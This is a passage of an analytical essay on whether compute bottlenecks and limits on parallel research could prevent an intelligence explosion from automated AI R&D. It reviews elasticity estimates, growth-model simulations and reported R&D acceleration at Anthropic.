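Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies themselves. They assumed that a company adjusts its mix of chips and staff as prices change, to get its research done as cheaply as possible. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and the company more than doubles its compute per employee, the two are good substitutes and σ is above 1. If it barely changes the mix, it needs both and σ is near 0. The slope of this equation is therefore an estimate of σ:

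$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

*K* is research compute, *H* is headcount, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

In their model, if σ is below 1, progress can explode on fixed hardware only if it would also explode with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider implausible. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but labour's exponent still reduces the returns. An exponent of 0.5 would halve Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95. Forethought deducted much less for the same limit.

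Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the second input and got opposite answers. The first version was raw compute, and the second was the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments that have to grow along with the company's largest training runs.

| Data used by Whitfill and Wu | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
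| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

The answers differ because compute and near-frontier experiments had opposite price trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when they can substitute a cheap input for an expensive one. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is experiments rather than compute, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not replace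 it with labor.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed enormously. They also say that the first version has better data, though even its result is less secure than they suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate falls on the other side of the crucial threshold, though within sampling error of it. Taken literally, it implies a ceiling of about 300.

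The data are weak throughout. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year, or $500 million out of $5 billion.

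A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. This problem is worst for the near-frontier estimate, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so the excellent statistical fit is not reassuring. With errors in the data taken into account, the 95% interval for this estimate reaches about 0.7, the same as the figure from manufacturing. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of input matters than it is for either value of σ.

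### Whether better algorithms provide more experiments

Davidson had anticipated this problem. He argued that companies want compute because it lets them run experiments, and that an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Better software would then increase both inputs. Doubling both doubles research output whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling would disappear.

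This fails if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier. Suppose a company can afford 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run, and a new algorithm halves the compute needed for any given result. It could now run 200 of the old experiments. But its largest run, on the same chips, now produces a model that would previously have needed twice the compute. To learn what works in that model, the company needs experiments that are also twice as powerful, and it can afford only 100 of those. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, the number of near-frontier experiments is

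$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

A gain in efficiency multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels out.

A company could avoid this in two ways. The gains cancel only if it uses them to build a more powerful model, so it could delay doing that and use them to run more experiments and more AI researchers instead. This would also delay the gains in capability that make researchers smarter. It could also increase *x*, the factor by which an experiment can be smaller than the frontier and still be informative. If experiments at a thousandth of the scale are informative enough, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x* doesn't affect whether progress explodes, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, *x* would keep rising, which would have the same effect as adding chips.

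Davidson's main evidence against the near-frontier version comes from the ten years before he wrote. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, he said, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. If he is right about the trend, σ cannot be close to zero, because adding researchers would not then have made up for the lost experiments. The trend would also contradict Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant. It is weaker evidence against a ρ of −0.4, at which more researchers could have offset a modest decline. The worldwide total is also weak evidence about individual companies, which may have kept up their own large experiments by spending more.

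Some of that progress also depended on growing scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, and after that capability cannot rise without more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. On fixed hardware they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. How much they would find is unknown.

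### The evidence in 2026 and the missing experiment

By September 2026 Eth and Davidson had co-written a more guarded paper with Chan and others, which describes the evidence on compute as "mixed". They write that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need this. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small training runs, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. In the same month Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 estimates of σ as inconclusive.

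Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of historical data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group innovates. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test is itself limited by compute, because few organisations have enough to check results at frontier scale.

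In September 2026, the randomised trial was still on Cunningham and colleagues' list of data to collect. In their version, an AI company would randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some or all of the people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

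The managers' answers would probably not settle the matter, because the formula gives almost the same result for a doubling of labour whether ρ is zero or −0.4. With 100 times the labour, however, progress would be ten times as fast if ρ is zero and only four times as fast if it is −0.4. A company could test this by running 100 times as many agents, though it could hardly hire 100 times as many people for a trial.

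Some of the tools for such a trial exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which an AI agent does research by dividing a limited budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping the rest of the set-up the same, to see how it affects the results. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary the number or ability of the agents separately from the compute available for experiments.

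*MLS-Bench* (2026) includes a test of how well agents use scarce compute. In the usual set-up, an agent working on language-model training could do three full training runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In a variant covering five tasks, it could divide the compute from the first two runs among experiments of any size. The agents generally did worse with this extra freedom. The variant did not change the amount of labour or compute, so it cannot be used to estimate σ. But it does show that the agents tested were poor at designing small, informative experiments, the skill that Davidson expects to allow more research on a fixed stock of chips.

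## Weak returns to parallel researchers and the size of the speed-up

Even a company with enough chips for every experiment would gain less and less from each extra researcher. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do identical work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of an algorithm is worth almost nothing. Trammell adds that many research tasks have to happen in order. Even a large number of extra engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually over several rounds. Similarly, in AI research, each step of a training run needs the result of the step before, and one experiment often determines which experiment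 is worth running next.

### The first jump in speed

In Forethought's August 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden include these losses in their law of motion for software, the equation that determines how fast software improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

*S* is the level of software, *L* is cognitive labour, *C* is experiment compute and *a* is a constant. The parallel penalty λ has a median of 0.6, the labour share α is 0.5, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.25. After full automation, *L* grows in proportion to *S*, while *C* stays fixed.

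ASARA replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden apply the parallel penalty to the extra researchers but not to the extra speed, since someone who thinks faster does not duplicate a colleague's work:

$$30^{0.5 \times 0.6} \times 30^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \times 5.5 \approx 15$$

Software would still improve 5.5 times as fast if the extra copies added nothing, and 30 times as fast if they caused no duplication. Weak returns to parallel work can therefore remove much of the initial speed-up, but the rest depends on whether faster thinking helps.

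Faster thinking helps less if experiments take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a project alternates between thinking and waiting for results, with half its time on each. Thinking 30 times as fast would then make the project only 1.9 times as fast. For the project to become 5.5 times as fast, waiting could take up no more than about 15% of the original time. Real researchers plan one experiment while another runs, and fast AI researchers could also stop failing runs early. They could run experiments one at a time on all the chips, so that each result informed the next design, but only to the extent that a single run can be spread over more chips. Forethought's model limits the amount of experiment compute but sets no minimum duration for an experiment, so 5.5 could be too high even if α is right.

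The fifteenfold figure is also about twice what the law of motion gives. In that equation λ applies to all research input, so thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 2.8, the same as having 30 times as many researchers. Multiplying the two factors gives 7.7.

### Whether parallel losses could stop the acceleration

After the first jump, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next by a factor of

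$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad p = \lambda\alpha, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

At the median values of *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 1.2, each doubling raises the pace of progress by about 3.5%. With *r* unchanged, halving *p* lowers this to 1.7% and doubling *p* raises it to 7.2%. Progress accelerates in all three cases because *r* stays above 1.

A lower λ would reduce *r* if β were known, but researchers estimate *r* directly from past progress, so the estimate already includes the effect of past duplication. If parallel work was more wasteful than Forethought assumes, ideas must also have become harder to find more slowly than it assumes, or past progress would have been slower than it was. The objection therefore weakens the case for acceleration only if losses from duplication get worse at a much larger scale.

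These growth models may not hold for an automated research workforce. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested them against growth of a few per cent a year. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, whereas an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. The models also imply that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress in a finite time, which is impossible if some problems have to be solved in sequence.

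Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes a correction in his July 2026 paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He assumes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides up their work, coordinates it and combines the results. Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is an example of this technology. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little from historical estimates of *r* about what happens when researchers become abundant and coordination becomes the limit.

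The outcome then depends on how quickly the technology for parallel work improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

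Forethought's median estimate of *r*, 1.2, leaves little room for such a shortfall. At that value, progress slows unless each doubling of software lets the company make productive use of at least 78% more labour. At an *r* of 2, the requirement would be only 41%. This calculation treats all the growth in labour as extra workers. Making each AI smarter or faster creates fewer coordination problems than adding workers, and Trammell names better research taste as one way around the limit.

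He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. This could bring a large one-time gain, but a company could still use only a finite number of researchers productively. Another disadvantage is that copies of current models share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he thinks developers could eventually make teams of AIs more diverse than human ones.

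Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion. He argues that forecasts lack a number they need, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. One way to measure it would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when extra agents stop helping.

Existing estimates of λ differ too much to be of much use here. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, while Forethought uses 0.6. The real gap is larger, because the model behind the 1.40 has no separate term for compute, so the comparable Forethought figure is its *p* of 0.3. Having 30 times as many researchers would make progress 117 times as fast with an exponent of 1.40, but only 2.8 times as fast with 0.3.

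The 1.40 estimate is hard to believe as a measure of what extra researchers add. When software and research staff both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but we can estimate each number separately only very poorly. Growing compute may also have inflated the figure. The exponent has a large effect on the timetable. With the same *r* and an exponent of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues put at 17 months would take about six years.

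### Estimates of the initial speed-up

Forethought compared its fifteenfold result with several estimates based on the judgement of AI researchers.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask five researchers for the total effect of ASARA | 10 |
| Ask the same five about each source of speed-up | 28 |
| Ask researchers how much less compute would slow them | 21 |
| Forecast for *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder | 5 |
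| Forethought's growth model | 15 |

The five researchers gave answers between 2 and 20 for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubled the mean to get a figure for software, because it attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute. When the same researchers answered separately about sources such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose from 5 to 14, which suggests that none of them had a firm estimate.

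The figure of 21 comes from the interviews for *AI 2027*, in which researchers said that a tenfold cut in compute would make their work 40% slower. Forethought's fifteenfold calculation gives compute an exponent of 0.5, which implies a slowdown of about 68%, so the interviewees thought compute mattered less than Forethought does. They were also considering only a tenfold cut, and compute per researcher would fall much further under ASARA.

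Forethought also offers a thought experiment in which an AI company has one thirtieth of its researchers and they think at one thirtieth of their normal speed. Progress would presumably slow drastically, so Forethought infers that a change in the opposite direction should help a great deal. This doesn't follow, because a severe shortage of researchers can greatly slow progress even if a surplus speeds it up only a little. In the model with a ceiling from the previous section, with ρ at −0.4, cutting labour 900-fold makes progress about 190 times slower, while raising it 900-fold makes progress only five times faster.

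Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8, which is lower than most of their estimates. They chose a cautious figure partly because AI systems that come before ASARA will already have found some of the easiest improvements.

### What the simulation adds

Forethought then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values for four quantities. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 and *p* from 0.15 to 0.6, all spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The fourth quantity, the room left for software to improve, ranged from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. In each run, *r* fell steadily to zero as software approached its limit.

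In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from software and hardware at recent rates. Software supplies only half of those gains, so if the chips stay fixed, it must improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in one.

A speed-up of more than six is therefore enough without any feedback. The next table compares Forethought's results with a calculation that uses the same ranges but keeps the pace constant after the first jump until software reaches its limit.

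| Outcome | Constant pace after the first jump | Forethought's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 0% | 12% |

The chance of three years of progress in one year depends almost entirely on the guess about the initial speed-up. Feedback barely affects this chance because progress speeds up in some runs and slows down in others. Feedback does matter for the more extreme outcomes, which depend on runs with a high *r*.

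With every quantity at its median, the initial jump again provides most of the gain. Software at first doubles every 11 days instead of every three months, which is enough for four years of progress in a year. Each doubling of software then raises the pace by 3.5%, so the pace would take another 20 software doublings to double. But *r* falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, so the pace peaks less than a third above where it started. In the typical run in which progress does accelerate, it accelerates more sharply. Half of these runs start with an *r* above 1.9, and if *r* stayed at that level, seven software doublings would be enough to double the pace.

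Training new models from scratch hardly changes the results. In Forethought's retraining variant, training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. If five doublings of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, it now takes six. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays at about 57%, and the chance of ten years in one is 19%, compared with 17% in the matching run without retraining. The variant also makes progress slow down more gradually in the runs where it slows, which keeps these figures from falling.

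But the variant assumes that training can always get shorter. At the median initial pace, software would double about eight times during a three-month training run, so developers would need either much shorter runs or ways to keep improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues say both are possible, but that there is no direct evidence of how much time either could save.

Another variant starts before ASARA and lets AI's contribution grow over five years. In this variant, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to more favourable assumptions, including a median *r* of 1.7, so the increase is not evidence that a gradual start makes an explosion more likely.

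The equations can make all these percentages look better supported than they are. One example is the estimate of how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that training ASARA will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, which leaves roughly four orders of magnitude to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people. They widen this to between two and six. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as better data and closer coordination, and guess a factor for each. Together these factors allow up to 14 further orders of magnitude, which they reduce to 10 because the total seemed extreme and some items might overlap. They call this input a "massive remaining uncertainty" and the whole model a "glorified BOTEC" (back-of-the-envelope calculation). The simulation can show what the guesses imply, but running it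 thousands of times does not make them more reliable.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best observation so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

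METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Growing compute supplies part of that progress, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

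Cotra means that each researcher works as if they were ten times faster, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring more people, however many it hired. Forethought's exponents support this distinction, because making researchers ten times faster makes software progress 3.2 times as fast, while having ten times as many researchers only doubles its speed. But Cotra assumes the exponent of 0.5 for labour, so her calculation can't show that this value is right.

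Anthropic's computing power kept growing, so METR's result does not test the case of fixed hardware. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but growth in the compute used for research could still explain some of it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In his model, allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. People also still did part of the research, so a doubling at Anthropic does not show what full automation would do.

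A faster pace could also level off. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what it would take for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, since both roughly tripled each year. The acceleration then sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

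Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cotra reports a twelvefold gain, but it comes from newer internal models. If those models score well above Opus 4.8, reaching the threshold would take more than a tenfold gain.

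The condition holds chips and human labour fixed, but the numbers used to estimate it come from years when both were growing. Experiment compute roughly tripled each year. The figure of 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If the best algorithms need growing scale to be useful, a doubling of efficiency on fixed hardware would add fewer points, and each point would have to raise research effort by more than 15% for the condition to hold.
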